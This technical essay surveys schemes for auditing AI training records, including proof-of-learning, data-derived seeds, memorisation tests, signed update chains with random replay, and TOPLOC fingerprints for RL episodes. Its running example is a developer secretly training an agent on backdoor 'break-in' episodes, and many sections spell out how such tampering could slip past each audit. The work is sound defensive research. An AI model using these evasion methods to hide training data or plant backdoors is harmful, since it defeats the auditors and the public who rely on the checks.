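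An exact match gives an auditor much stronger evidence than a near match. If replaying a step produces exactly the recorded hash, undeclared data can't have affected that step even slightly. But Donaghy and colleagues published all their data, which a developer hiding episodes wouldn't do.

### How many updates the auditor has to replay

Exact replay catches every false update that the auditor replays, but replaying all of them costs at least as much as the original run. If a fraction $f$ of the recorded updates is false and the auditor replays $n$ at random, a simpler form of Berghoff's formula gives the chance of catching at least one:

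$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

In the running example, 1% would be 100 false updates out of 10,000. With 300 random replays, the auditor catches at least one with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. If a fraction $f$ of the updates is false, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about $3/f$ replays, however long the run is.

The auditor is much less likely to catch the developer if only a single update was falsified. If one of the run's 10,000 updates is false, an auditor who replays 100 has only a 1% chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 9,500 different updates. One false update could contain 100 undeclared episodes, which might be enough to plant a backdoor.

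A tolerance lowers the odds of detection further. If a false update's discrepancy falls within the tolerance half the time, 300 replays have about a 78% chance of catching the developer with 1% false updates, down from 95% without a tolerance.

These percentages hold only if the auditor chooses which parts to replay at random, after the developer has committed to the whole record. Jia and colleagues' rule of replaying the largest weight changes gives no such probability. They note that enough random replays would make an auditor confident, but they preferred the rule that needs less computation.

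Donaghy and colleagues hope to avoid sampling by having many volunteers each check a few steps until together they have covered every step. Their run had roughly 85,000 steps. If the volunteers picked steps at random, 85,000 checks would leave about 37% of the steps unchecked, so somebody would have to coordinate the volunteers.

### Proving effort, ownership or data

Jia and colleagues required that forging a proof take at least as much computation as honest training. They argued that their scheme meets this requirement because it is hard to run training backwards from the final weights to a plausible starting point. If someone passes the check after spending as much computation as the original developer, they call it an "honest spoof" and don't count it as breaking the protocol.

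That makes sense for a thief, who wants the model without paying for the training, but it does little for an auditor who wants to know about the data. The developer in the running example trained its agent and paid for the computation. It may have a strong reason to hide the break-in episodes, and might pay for a second training run if that would produce a convincing false record. The auditor needs false claims about the data to fail no matter how much the developer spends on them. The auditor also needs to know that no second dataset could pass as the origin of the same weights, a property called uniqueness.

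The definition also didn't say clearly which forgeries the checks should catch. Arun and colleagues say that proof-of-learning lacks rigorous security guarantees. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the whole family of schemes. They argue that the designers relied on intuition and experiments to tell honest records from false ones, and that this is why simple attacks soon defeated schemes that had seemed secure.

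They start again with a formal definition. A training record consists of a method for choosing the starting weights, a sequence of training algorithms, a sequence of datasets and a sequence of checkpoints. Each checkpoint follows from the one before:

$$M_{i+1} = M_i + T_i(M_i, D_i) + z_i$$

where $M_i$ is the model at checkpoint $i$, $T_i$ is the change that the training algorithm calculates from that model and the dataset $D_i$, and $z_i$ is hardware noise no larger than a fixed bound $B$. A forged record can meet this condition too, so Chang and colleagues look for other differences. They first write down what a forger can and can't do, so that anyone can see which attacks their argument covers. If the forger tampers with the training algorithms, the checkpoints depend less on the data than they do in an honest record. If the forger makes up the data, those data have a different distribution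 from the honest data.

They derive a new test from this. If a record is honest, an auditor should be able to work backwards from the checkpoints and training algorithms to some data that would lead training along a similar path, and those data should resemble what the model was supposed to learn from. The auditor creates synthetic data, without looking at the real training data, and adjusts them until training on them follows the recorded path. The auditor then trains new models on the synthetic data and measures their accuracy on separate test examples. If several parties claim to own the model, the one whose record leads to the highest average accuracy wins.

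This could suit a patent office with two rival claimants, but an AI auditor usually has only one developer and so has no other score to compare with the developer's. The test examples also show only whether the synthetic data are broadly of the right kind. A few hundred break-in episodes among a million could leave the accuracy almost unchanged, and the auditor would never have seen them.

In *PoLO*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aim to prove both training effort and ownership, because the company that trains a model may not own it. Their method uses watermarks, which are hidden patterns that the training program writes into the weights and the owner can later detect. It divides training into short stretches and gives each its own watermark, calculated by hashing part of the weights from the end of the previous stretch. This links the watermarks much like the entries in a hash chain.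 An auditor checks a stretch by extracting its watermark, without retraining anything or seeing any data.

Deng and colleagues report that checking a proof takes 1.5% to 10% of the resources needed in earlier proof-of-learning schemes, and that forging one takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one. At the low end, the extra 10% wouldn't deter many forgers. The difficulty of forgery is irrelevant to a data auditor, because the developer could train on a million break-in episodes and still produce a genuine chain of watermarks, which ties each stretch of training to the one before but contains no information about the episodes.

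### Replacing the cost of forgery with a chance of detection

An auditor concerned with data needs a different guarantee, soundness, which means that a record with a given number of false updates will pass with at most a stated probability. Recent work on random audits aims for this. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma prove such a bound for their own system and compare it with the approach in Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's *Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (2026). According to Liu and Sharma, that approach involves saving full checkpoints and replaying some of them, which takes substantial resources from both the developer and the auditor.

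Liu and Sharma replay updates while training is still running. A program running alongside the training code records every update in a signed chain. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the optimiser's internal state and the batch. The program picks about 1% of the updates at random and immediately reruns them using the computation the developer declared, so no one has to store full checkpoints for a later audit.

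The system has to fingerprint the weights at every update. To make this faster than hashing all the weights, Liu and Sharma's program first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much smaller matrix and hashes the result. They prove that changing only a few weights will almost surely change this fingerprint. A change that stays hidden has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect by replay.

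For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is much lower than that of Donaghy and colleagues' method, but the replays run on the developer's own hardware, so the system doesn't have to reproduce results across different chips. In tests, it caught tampering almost every time when at least as much data was altered as other researchers had found sufficient for poisoning.

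Those tests spread the altered data evenly over the run, so many updates were false. Cheating is harder to detect when only a few updates are false. If the program replays each update with a probability of 1%, it misses a single false update 99% of the time, but it misses all of 300 false updates only about 5% of the time. A higher replay rate would help but would require more computation.

The guarantee also depends on who runs the program that picks and checks the updates. Here it runs on the developer's computer. Liu and Sharma's theory allows for a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but for speed they use a scrambled program that is supposed to be too hard to take apart or imitate. They acknowledge that this difficulty is an engineering assumption. A developer that imitated the program could sign a chain in which every replay appeared to succeed.

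## Proof-of-training-data: tying the weights to one dataset

Choi and colleagues proposed *proof-of-training-data*, a stricter standard than proof-of-learning. It is a protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a given set of weights.

### What the protocol has to guarantee

Let $D^*$ be the data the developer really used, $M^*$ the settings and $W^*$ the final weights. The developer also supplies evidence $J^*$, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. The auditor runs a procedure $V$ that outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject. An honest developer should nearly always pass:

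$$\Pr[V(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*) = 1] \ge 1 - \delta_1$$

A developer that names any other dataset $D$ should nearly always fail, whatever settings $M$ and evidence $J$ it can feasibly compute:

$$\Pr[V(D, M, J, W^*) = 0] \ge 1 - \delta_2$$

Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ have to be far below one half. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to go undetected, so a high chance of detection should be enough to deter lying.

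The second inequality, taken literally, applies even to a dataset that differs from the true one in a single item. Choi and colleagues concede that no efficient protocol can meet this requirement, because an auditor who does much less work than the original run will almost certainly miss a change to a few items. Repeating every run in full would require a government to use as much computation as all AI developers together. The researchers therefore focus on lies about a substantial part of the data, and they call their methods heuristic, not proven.

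Proof-of-training-data can be divided into two conditions. *Faithfulness* means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. *Uniqueness* means that no second dataset could also lead, through valid checkpoints, to the same weights. Uniqueness fails trivially unless there is some restriction on which runs count. For example, a developer could declare that its run started from weights identical to the final ones, which would require almost no data.

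Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, found that a small image classifier's weights can be consistent with more than one dataset within an auditor's tolerance. The danger now looks smaller, because Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the noise that hardware introduces into honest training and found that the errors in existing false records are often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of the noise would reject those records. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that finding different, valid data with exactly the same effect may be infeasible even for simple models. If they are right, exact replay of the kind Donaghy and colleagues built would rule out such false records.

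### Letting the data decide the starting weights and the order

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A developer that can pick these freely can look for choices that suit a false record. Choi and colleagues remove most of this freedom by calculating the random seed from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{rand}\big)$$

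Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the data items, $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, and $s_{rand}$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators turn $s$ into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the data. The developer does not train on the last few items in that order, so the auditor has unseen data for comparison.

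Changing one bit of one item changes that item's hash, which changes the seed and therefore all the starting weights and the order of the training data. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18 stretches of training between checkpoints. After a reshuffle, each item would have a 1 in 18 chance of landing in its old stretch, so about 94% of the data would move to a different one. A developer that secretly replaced one document in its declared dataset after training would have to present an order that doesn't match its checkpoints for nearly all of the data.

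The developer could try many values of $s_{rand}$, or many tiny edits to the data, to find an order that fits. But even 100 items have about $9 \times 10^{157}$ possible orders, and if $H$ behaves like an ideal random function, no search method is better than guessing.

The rule also makes it hard to design data that push the weights in a chosen direction. The developer would need to know the weights at the moment the data enter training, but those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the data. Data that pushed the weights the same way under any conditions would get around this, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make them.

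Choi and colleagues are less certain that nobody could find a seed whose starting weights lead to a chosen final model. For a purely linear model, the rule gives no protection, since every start leads to nearly the same end. Networks with hidden layers have many equivalent solutions, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 20 units has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to each. Reaching one particular arrangement would therefore take an enormous number of attempts, provided the arrangements lie far apart. They leave open exactly when that condition holds.

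An auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes alone. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, so the developer has to reveal only the items needed for later tests. But the hashes have no salt, so the auditor could still test guesses against them, as with Berghoff's list of training items.

The rule requires the whole dataset to exist before training starts, so Choi and colleagues say it can't be applied to reinforcement learning. If data arrive in instalments, the developer can compute a new seed for each one, as long as each is big enough that nobody can search through its possible orders.

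The seed rule doesn't stop a developer from training on extra data. The developer could derive the seed from the declared dataset, follow the resulting order exactly, and insert undeclared batches between the declared ones.

### Testing what the model remembers

The auditor still needs evidence that the checkpoints came from the declared data in the declared order. Replay would provide it, but the auditor has enough compute to replay only a few stretches. Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less compute and works on every stretch. It relies on the fact that a language model fits the data it has just trained on slightly better than other data.

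Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch. Later steps do the same for other batches and partly undo the earlier adjustment. The reduction in loss from training on an item is therefore greatest at the next checkpoint and then fades.

To measure the advantage, the auditor compares the loss on an item $d$ with the average loss on the held-out data $D_v$:

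$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

A positive value means that the model with weights $W$ predicts the item better than it predicts typical unseen data. Some items are easy for any model, so the change between two neighbouring checkpoints is more informative:

$$\Delta(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

In an invented example, the loss on one document falls from 3.34 to 3.21 over a stretch of training, while the average loss on held-out documents falls from 3.32 to 3.30. The document's advantage rises from −0.02 to 0.09, so $\Delta$ is 0.11. The model improved much more on this document than on the held-out documents, as expected if it trained on the document during that stretch.

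A single item proves little because $\Delta$ is noisy. To check the order, the auditor finds the median $\Delta$ for items from the whole dataset and counts how many items declared for a given stretch of training lie above it. If the declared order were unrelated to the real one, each item would have a 50% chance of lying above the median. In a sample of 100 items, 60 or more would then lie above it by chance about 3% of the time, and 70 or more about once in 25,000 times.

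A variant of the test estimates how much of the declared data the developer left out of training. The auditor finds the value of $\Delta$ that 10% of held-out items fall below. Suppose 2% of the items declared for a stretch also fall below that value. Skipped items should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer had skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of the stretch, at least $0.10\,\kappa$ of its items would fall below it. The fraction skipped is therefore at most 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%. This is only an upper limit, so a high result doesn't prove that any data was skipped, but it is a reason to replay the stretch.

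Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to small models. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to show that someone had built a model from another developer's. They studied two open families, Pythia and OLMo, using models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For more than 40 models that had been through further training, they tested whether how well the model predicted the original training examples correlated with the order in which those examples had appeared. In all but six cases, the correlation was so strong that chance would produce it less than about once in a hundred million tries. A Pythia model trained separately on similar data showed almost no correlation with the same order. The order of the data can therefore leave a trace that lasts to the end of training and through further training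 afterward.

### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tried these tests in 2023, mainly on GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tried them on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose makers had published the exact data order. In each case, the model's advantage on a stretch of data was generally greatest at the first checkpoint after training on it. A sample of 1% of the data was usually enough to show this. The effect was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the steps become smaller. It had almost disappeared by then in the smallest Pythia model.

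The new tests require the auditor to do about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. The auditor measures the loss on 1% of each stretch's items at the checkpoints before and after, and on two comparison samples of the same size. That amounts to running the model on 4% of the data, and running a model on data takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Replaying just one of GPT-2's 18 stretches would add another 5.6%.

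Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false record. In one, the developer joins the start of one run to the end of another and presents them as a single run, which hides whatever data the second run used earlier. The weights change abruptly at the join, and the next checkpoint lacks the usual traces of the data that supposedly came before it. In another, the developer invents checkpoints by averaging real ones. These can show smooth improvement on held-out data, but they failed the memorisation test because they did not come from training on the declared data.

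The test for skipped data distinguished stretches of GPT-2 training that used all the data from stretches in which the developer had left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the items. It also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but its upper limit was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model.

The memorisation test can't detect undeclared additions. An auditor can measure the loss only on items it knows about, and training on other data in the same stretch barely affects the result. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of GPT-2 training and, in a separate trial, 5% more data consisting of computer code. The memorisation results looked the same as for an honest run. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and replaying the stretch revealed the mismatch.

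If the developer spreads undeclared data over most of the run, replaying a few random stretches will probably expose it. If the developer adds a large amount in a few places, unusual weight changes show the auditor where to replay. The developer could keep the weight changes normal by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, but then the test for skipped data may flag the stretch. The tests miss modest additions in a few stretches, which might include a few dozen break-in episodes.

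### Recording every update while training runs

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, records every update, which leaves far less room for additions than saving checkpoints a thousand updates apart. They developed it mainly so researchers could support the claims in their papers without asking reviewers to repeat expensive training runs, but a safety auditor could ask for the same kind of record.

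Their program replays 1% of updates. After each update finishes, the program hashes its fingerprints with the previous entry and a one-time number for the run, and uses the result as a random draw to decide whether to replay the update. The developer has therefore committed to the update before anyone can know whether the program will replay it. The fingerprints after one update must match those before the next, so the developer can't insert unrecorded steps between them. After signing each entry, the program hashes the signing key to make a new one and never uses the old key again.

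The fingerprint of the weights is a hash of a *low-rank sketch*, the small matrix produced by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix. In a toy example, if a row of weights is 4, 1 and 2 and the fixed multipliers are 2, 3 and 5, the sketch is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 21. Changing any one weight changes the sketch, but changing two can leave it the same, as with the weights 7, −1 and 2, which also give 21.

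The real multipliers are random and have many columns. Liu and Sharma prove that if the sketch keeps $l$ numbers for each row of weights, any change to the weights that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least $l+1$ weights in every row it changes. With 20 numbers per row, that means at least 21 weights.

Afterwards, the auditor checks the signatures, the links and the random draws. The auditor also applies the same multipliers to the delivered model's weights and looks for the resulting fingerprint, to confirm that the model belongs to the chain. Liu and Sharma ran these checks on a single core of an ordinary processor, so the auditor doesn't need the developer's hardware.

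They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. They measured the overheads of at most 19% in time and 11% in memory on the largest model, which they split across two GPUs. With this split, the program can copy data while the GPUs exchange results.

### Searching for a passage

An auditor can also use the chain to check whether a particular passage was in the training data. The program records a *rolling hash* for every run of $L$ consecutive tokens in a batch. To compute it, the program treats the tokens as digits of a number in some base $a$ and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If the tokens were the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, with $L = 3$ and base 10, the program would record 314, 141 and 415, which are already smaller than the prime and so need no division.

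The auditor answers an *inclusion query* by hashing the passage in the same way and finding a match, and an *exclusion query* by confirming that no match exists. Choi and colleagues' tests can't answer exclusion queries, because they can't provide evidence about a passage the developer never declared. An exclusion result still depends on the chain being exhaustive. It also covers only exact wording, so changing one token in every run of $L$ tokens would avoid a match. An auditor looking for break-in episodes would need to know their text almost exactly, and a world model can keep generating variations.

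The rolling hashes also seem unsuitable for secret data. Multiplying one hash by the base and subtracting the result from the next hash cancels everything except the token that left the window and the one that entered. In the toy example, 141 − 10 × 314 = −2,999, which is 1 − 3 × 1,000, so the 3 left and the 1 entered. With a real vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a computer could quickly try every possibility. Going by the published formula, anyone who knows the base and the prime could reconstruct much of the training text. This hardly matters for a public dataset, but the developer in the running example couldn't publish such a record without exposing its episodes.

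### How strong the guarantee is

In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system caught false updates about as often as random replay of 1% should. Their proven guarantee for the worst case is much weaker. When the program replays an update, it compares the sketch, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. A change that affects the optimiser's state can't escape a replay. But if a change leaves both the state and the sketch intact, the replay catches it only if the chosen weight is one of those altered. Ignoring the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography, the probability that $k$ false updates all escape is at most

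$$\left(1 - p\,\frac{g}{N}\right)^k$$

where $p$ is the share of updates replayed, $N$ is the number of weights, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that a change hidden from the sketch can alter. Take $p = 0.01$, $N$ = 2 billion and $g = 21$. Even if all 10,000 updates in the running example were false, the formula would guarantee only about a one-in-a-million chance of detection.

Real tampering would probably be much easier to catch. Training on different data alters most of the weights, and nearly any such change will show up in the sketch. Liu and Sharma also searched for weights that would change a 100-million-weight model's output on chosen text without changing the sketch, but every altered set of weights they report was detectable from the sketch. This is encouraging, but a failed search on a small model is weaker evidence than a proof.

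The developer also mustn't be able to keep restarting until the random draws happen to miss every false update. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take about 100 full training runs, but the number depends on how many updates are false. It would take about 20 runs for 300 false updates, and usually just one for a single false update. Protection depends on a rule that each one-time number is good for only one attempt, with an abandoned run counting as a failure. Since long runs can stop because of faulty hardware, an auditor would probably have to allow some restarts, and a dishonest developer could claim them too.

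### What the auditor has to take on trust

The chain begins with the starting weights. Liu and Sharma assume that the auditor has these weights and that they contain nothing undeclared. The auditor can't confirm the second assumption by inspecting billions of numbers. A developer could train on break-in episodes first, outside the record, and declare the result as its starting point. The chain would then accurately record only the training that came afterwards. For a model trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues' seed rule would close this gap, because it lets the auditor calculate what the starting weights should be.

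Replay checks each update against a declared update function, the compiled program that computes new weights from the old weights, the optimiser state and a batch. The program could hide training data, because the auditor may see only its hash. Liu and Sharma therefore require it to be self-contained and below a certain size, so that it can't hold a whole training set. That limit would have to be strict, since 100 episodes of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, take up only 4 megabytes. An auditor worried about a small backdoor would want to read the program as well as check its size.

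The weakest assumption is that the developer can't imitate or alter the obfuscated program, which runs in the same Python process as the training code. The program repeatedly checks that nobody has modified its functions, which Liu and Sharma describe as a best-effort defence. They haven't commissioned a full security audit, but they gave the AI coding agent Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid but false record. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. A developer with a billion-dollar model to protect could have a team of specialists work on the same task for months.

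The table sets the two designs against the six claims that a developer might make about its training data.

| Claim | Choi and colleagues | Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Statistical evidence that most of the declared data entered each stretch | Exact search for passages of at least $L$ tokens |
| Integrity | Any later change to the dataset gives a different seed, but the seed carries no date | Signed, timestamped hash chain |
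| Origin | Seed rule, memorisation tests and replay of selected stretches | Linked fingerprints for every update and replay of about 1% |
| Exhaustiveness | Weak: misses modest additions in a few stretches | Stronger if many updates are false, but only a 1% chance of replaying any single one; depends on the starting weights and the obfuscated program |
| Property | The auditor receives the data and can examine them | Exact-text searches only, unless the developer hands over the data |
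| Influence | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Choi and colleagues' design requires the developer to trust the auditor, and Liu and Sharma's requires the auditor to trust a program on the developer's computer. Rival states seem unlikely to accept either arrangement as it stands.

For an ordinary dataset, an auditor could reasonably ask for both a seed computed from the data, to fix the starting weights, and a signed chain that accounts for every later update. For episodes generated during training, only the chain is available, because it can record batches that didn't exist when training began. An entry in the chain would show that a batch went into an update, but not whether the declared world model and policy had produced it.

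## Experience generated while the model trains

Generated experience leaves an auditor with no dataset to examine in advance, because the current weights shape each new batch and every earlier batch shaped those weights. If $w_t$ stands for the policy's weights at the start of round $t$, $E$ for the world model and reward function, and $s_t$ for the random numbers used in that round, then

$$B_t = G(w_t, E, s_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{t+1} = U(w_t, B_t)$$

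where $G$ is the program that generates a batch of episodes and $U$ is the program that updates the weights.

Replay and memorisation tests check only the second equation. An auditor can also check the first. A developer can put anything it likes into a text corpus, but has much less freedom if every episode must come from a stated policy, in a stated world model, with random numbers the developer didn't choose.

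### A new seed for every batch

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning and methods that train several models together, because the data don't exist in advance. When data arrive in stages, they allow each instalment a new seed, which sets the order in which the program uses the items.

In the running example, the order of the 100 episodes in a batch makes no difference, because a single gradient step averages over all 100. There are also too many possible orders for the developer to search.

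A seed would have more effect in larger rounds. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 32 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained on mathematics and programming tasks. Each round produced 4,096 responses, which the program divided among eight updates. A seed could pick one of the more than $10^{3600}$ ways to divide them evenly. An auditor using the memorisation test would then need checkpoints from within the round, because the test can only narrow down when the model trained on an item to the interval between two checkpoints.

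Even so, the seed would control only the order of the episodes, not their contents. With a fixed dataset, the developer has to choose the items before it knows the weights, so it can't design them to suit those weights. In reinforcement learning, the developer needs the current weights to generate the data. It could write or select episodes to suit those weights, and the new seed would only shuffle them afterwards. Choi and colleagues leave defences for this setting to future work.

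### A record for each round

A developer could combine published techniques into a record that covers generation as well as training. The design below is one such combination and has not been tested as a system.

Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree containing salted hashes of the starting policy, the world model, any other environment code, the reward function, the list of tasks, the update program and the *selection rule*, which picks the episodes the program trains on. Each round then has five steps.

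1. *Commit to the policy.* The developer publishes the hash of $w_t$. It can't later name a different policy as the source of the episodes. INTELLECT-2's training machines already published a SHA-256 hash of each new set of weights, so that the machines generating episodes could check their copies.
2. *Draw a seed.* The seed is $s_t = H(H(w_t) \,\|\, t \,\|\, R_t)$, where $R_t$ is a random value that a public source announces after step 1. Lottery numbers would do, and services called randomness beacons publish such values at regular intervals. The developer can't try many seeds until one produces the episodes it wants.
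3. *Generate the episodes.* The program numbers them and calculates the random numbers for each from $s_t$ and the episode's number. These random numbers pick the task, the starting situation, the policy's actions and any random part of the world model's response. This rules out handwritten episodes, provided the auditor can check that an episode follows from its seed.
4. *Commit to every episode.* The developer publishes a Merkle root over all the round's episodes and their rewards, including the episodes that the program will discard. It can't edit an episode afterwards, and a deleted one leaves a gap in the numbering.
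5. *Update the weights.* The program applies the selection rule, computes $w_{t+1}$ and adds an entry to a hash chain with the hashes of the old and new policies, the seed and the root. If the auditor replays this update, undeclared data will show up as a mismatch. The next round has to start from the policy with which this one ended.

If each round needed a new public value and one appeared every minute, 10,000 rounds would take at least a week. That wouldn't slow the training of a large model much, since a round of INTELLECT-2 took more than 20 minutes. In a faster run, one public value could serve many rounds, because the developer has already committed to everything else that determines the episodes.

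Step 4 includes discarded episodes because a developer can steer training just by choosing which episodes to keep. Suppose 1% of the episodes the current policy generates contain a break-in. An unselected batch of 100 would contain about one. A developer could instead generate 10,000 episodes and train only on the 100 or so with break-ins. Each of those would have come from the declared policy and world model, so it would pass any test of its origin. The selection would be detectable only from the roughly 9,900 discarded episodes.

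Selection makes training work better, so an auditor can't just forbid it. In a test with a smaller model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards barely improved until they removed problems the model solved more than half the time or less than one-eighth of the time. They also discarded responses during training and kept generating until they had a full batch of useful ones. The developer therefore has to declare its selection rule, and the auditor has to read it.

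The seeds also make interrupted runs less suspicious, because a developer that claims a hardware failure has to repeat the round with the same seed and, if generation is exactly reproducible, will get the same episodes. But the auditor replays only a sample of the rounds, so a single false round among 10,000 would probably go undetected.

A perfect record would also not show whether the agent's rewards were correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies automatic checkers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. It proves that the complete training record, including the weights and gradients, has the same probability distribution whether or not the checker accepted wrong answers, so no program that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. An auditor also needs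 separate judgements of at least some of the responses.

### Recording seeds or recording episodes

A developer might offer to record only the seeds, since a policy, a world model and a seed together determine an episode. The seeds for all 10,000 rounds would take 320 kilobytes. Storing all one million episodes in full would take 40 gigabytes if they average 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes each, which is still little for a company that trains large models. Video episodes would need far more.

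Recreating an episode from its seed also requires the policy from that round. For a model with 7 billion weights at 16-bit precision, each policy takes about 14 gigabytes, so storing 10,000 of them would take 140 terabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that most updates in reinforcement learning are so small that, at 16-bit precision, about 99% of the weights stay exactly the same from one update to the next. They therefore send only the changed weights, as patches, to the machines that generate episodes. For a 7-billion-weight model, these patches averaged 108 megabytes, and every machine that applied one recovered the weights exactly. Patches for all 10,000 rounds would take about 1.1 terabytes.

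The patches preserve the 16-bit weights that generate episodes. To replay an update, the auditor also needs the more precise 32-bit weights and the optimiser's internal state, which the patches leave out.

The developer needs to commit to the seeds before generating episodes and to the episodes afterwards, because each commitment protects against a different kind of cheating. A developer that records only the episodes could have generated many batches and kept the one it preferred. If it records only the seeds, an auditor who recreates an episode has no original to compare it with, and the developer can blame the hardware when a replayed update doesn't match.

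### Reading an episode back and generating it again

An auditor with the seed, the policy and the logged episode can check the episode in two ways. The auditor can *regenerate* it by running the policy and world model again from the seed and comparing the result with the log. The auditor can also *read it back* by feeding the logged text through the policy and checking what the policy computes at each position, without sampling new text.

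Regenerating an episode may not reproduce it, because a small difference in rounding between chips can change which token is chosen. A language model assigns a probability to each possible token, and the program uses a random number to choose among them. Suppose the model gives "list" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" a probability of 0.4, and the program picks "list" if the random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.59998, the agent lists some files. On another chip, rounding might change the probability of "list" to 0.59997. With the same random number, the agent would then delete the files, and the rest of the episode would differ too.

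During a short replay of training, rounding errors stay small, so the auditor can allow a tolerance. But no tolerance can account for a regenerated episode that has branched off from the original. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, 63% of 10,000-token episodes would branch off.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of such differences, including the GPU model, the version of its software, and how the program divides work among chips. Adding numbers in a fixed order, as Donaghy and colleagues did in their training run, would in principle make generation exactly repeatable too, but would probably slow it down.

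Regeneration also takes a lot of computation. For INTELLECT-2, generating the responses took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so an auditor who regenerated everything in a round would do several times more work than one who only replayed the update.

Reading an episode back avoids both problems. If rounding would have changed a token, the auditor sees one mismatch and continues from the logged token, so the difference doesn't spread. The model can also process all the logged tokens at once, whereas it has to generate them one at a time. Jaghouar and colleagues say their checks run up to 100 times faster than generation.

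Publicly drawn seeds would make reading back a much stricter check. The auditor would know the policy's probabilities and the random number at each position, so they could work out which token the program should have picked. An honestly recorded episode would have very few mismatches, all at positions where the random number fell close to a boundary, like the 0.59998 above.

If the developer instead took the text from somewhere else, and the policy gave its tokens an average probability of 90%, about 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens would not match the seed. Even a single altered token would usually stand out, because its random number probably wouldn't lie near a boundary. The developer would still have a little freedom, because it could generate a round on several kinds of chip and keep the version it liked best.

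### Fingerprints that tie an episode to a policy

Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC so that customers could check whether a company was running the language model it had promised. At each position in a text, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and uses it to calculate the probabilities of the next token. Hidden states differ greatly between models, so they are good evidence of which model did the computation, but they take up a lot of space. For a model with 8 billion weights, the hidden states for 32 tokens take up 262 kilobytes, while TOPLOC stores 258 bytes, less than a thousandth as much.

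It works as follows.

1. Once every 32 tokens, the program finds the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden state. Rounding errors mostly affect the smaller values.
2. It treats each value and its place in the list as a point on a graph, and calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. (It works with whole numbers and remainders to avoid further rounding.) The polynomial's coefficients are the fingerprint.
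3. The checker reads the text back, finds the 128 largest values in its own copy of the hidden state, and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives for the same places.
4. The checker accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, and the rest are close enough in their remaining digits.

In the tests, honest fingerprints had at most 28 such mismatches, even when the checker used a different GPU or different software. Fingerprints had at least 67 when someone had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to always praise tacos, and at least 125 when a different model had produced the text. The method made no errors in these tests.

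The fingerprints for the million episodes in the running example would take up about 81 gigabytes, twice as much as the episodes themselves but far less than the 82 terabytes needed for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-weight model.

A valid fingerprint shows that the declared model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose the tokens with a cheap model and use the expensive one only to compute the hidden states. Similarly, a developer could write a harmless episode by hand, run it through the declared policy and get a valid fingerprint. An auditor would need the seeds to catch this.

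Ong and colleagues also warn that slight gradient updates to a model are much harder to detect than a change of model. Reinforcement learning updates are slight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that over 98% of the 16-bit weights were still identical after eight updates. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell which of several neighbouring policies generated an episode. This matters little if all of those policies are in the record, because they would behave much alike, but it matters more if the developer generated episodes with a copy of the policy that it had secretly trained a little further.

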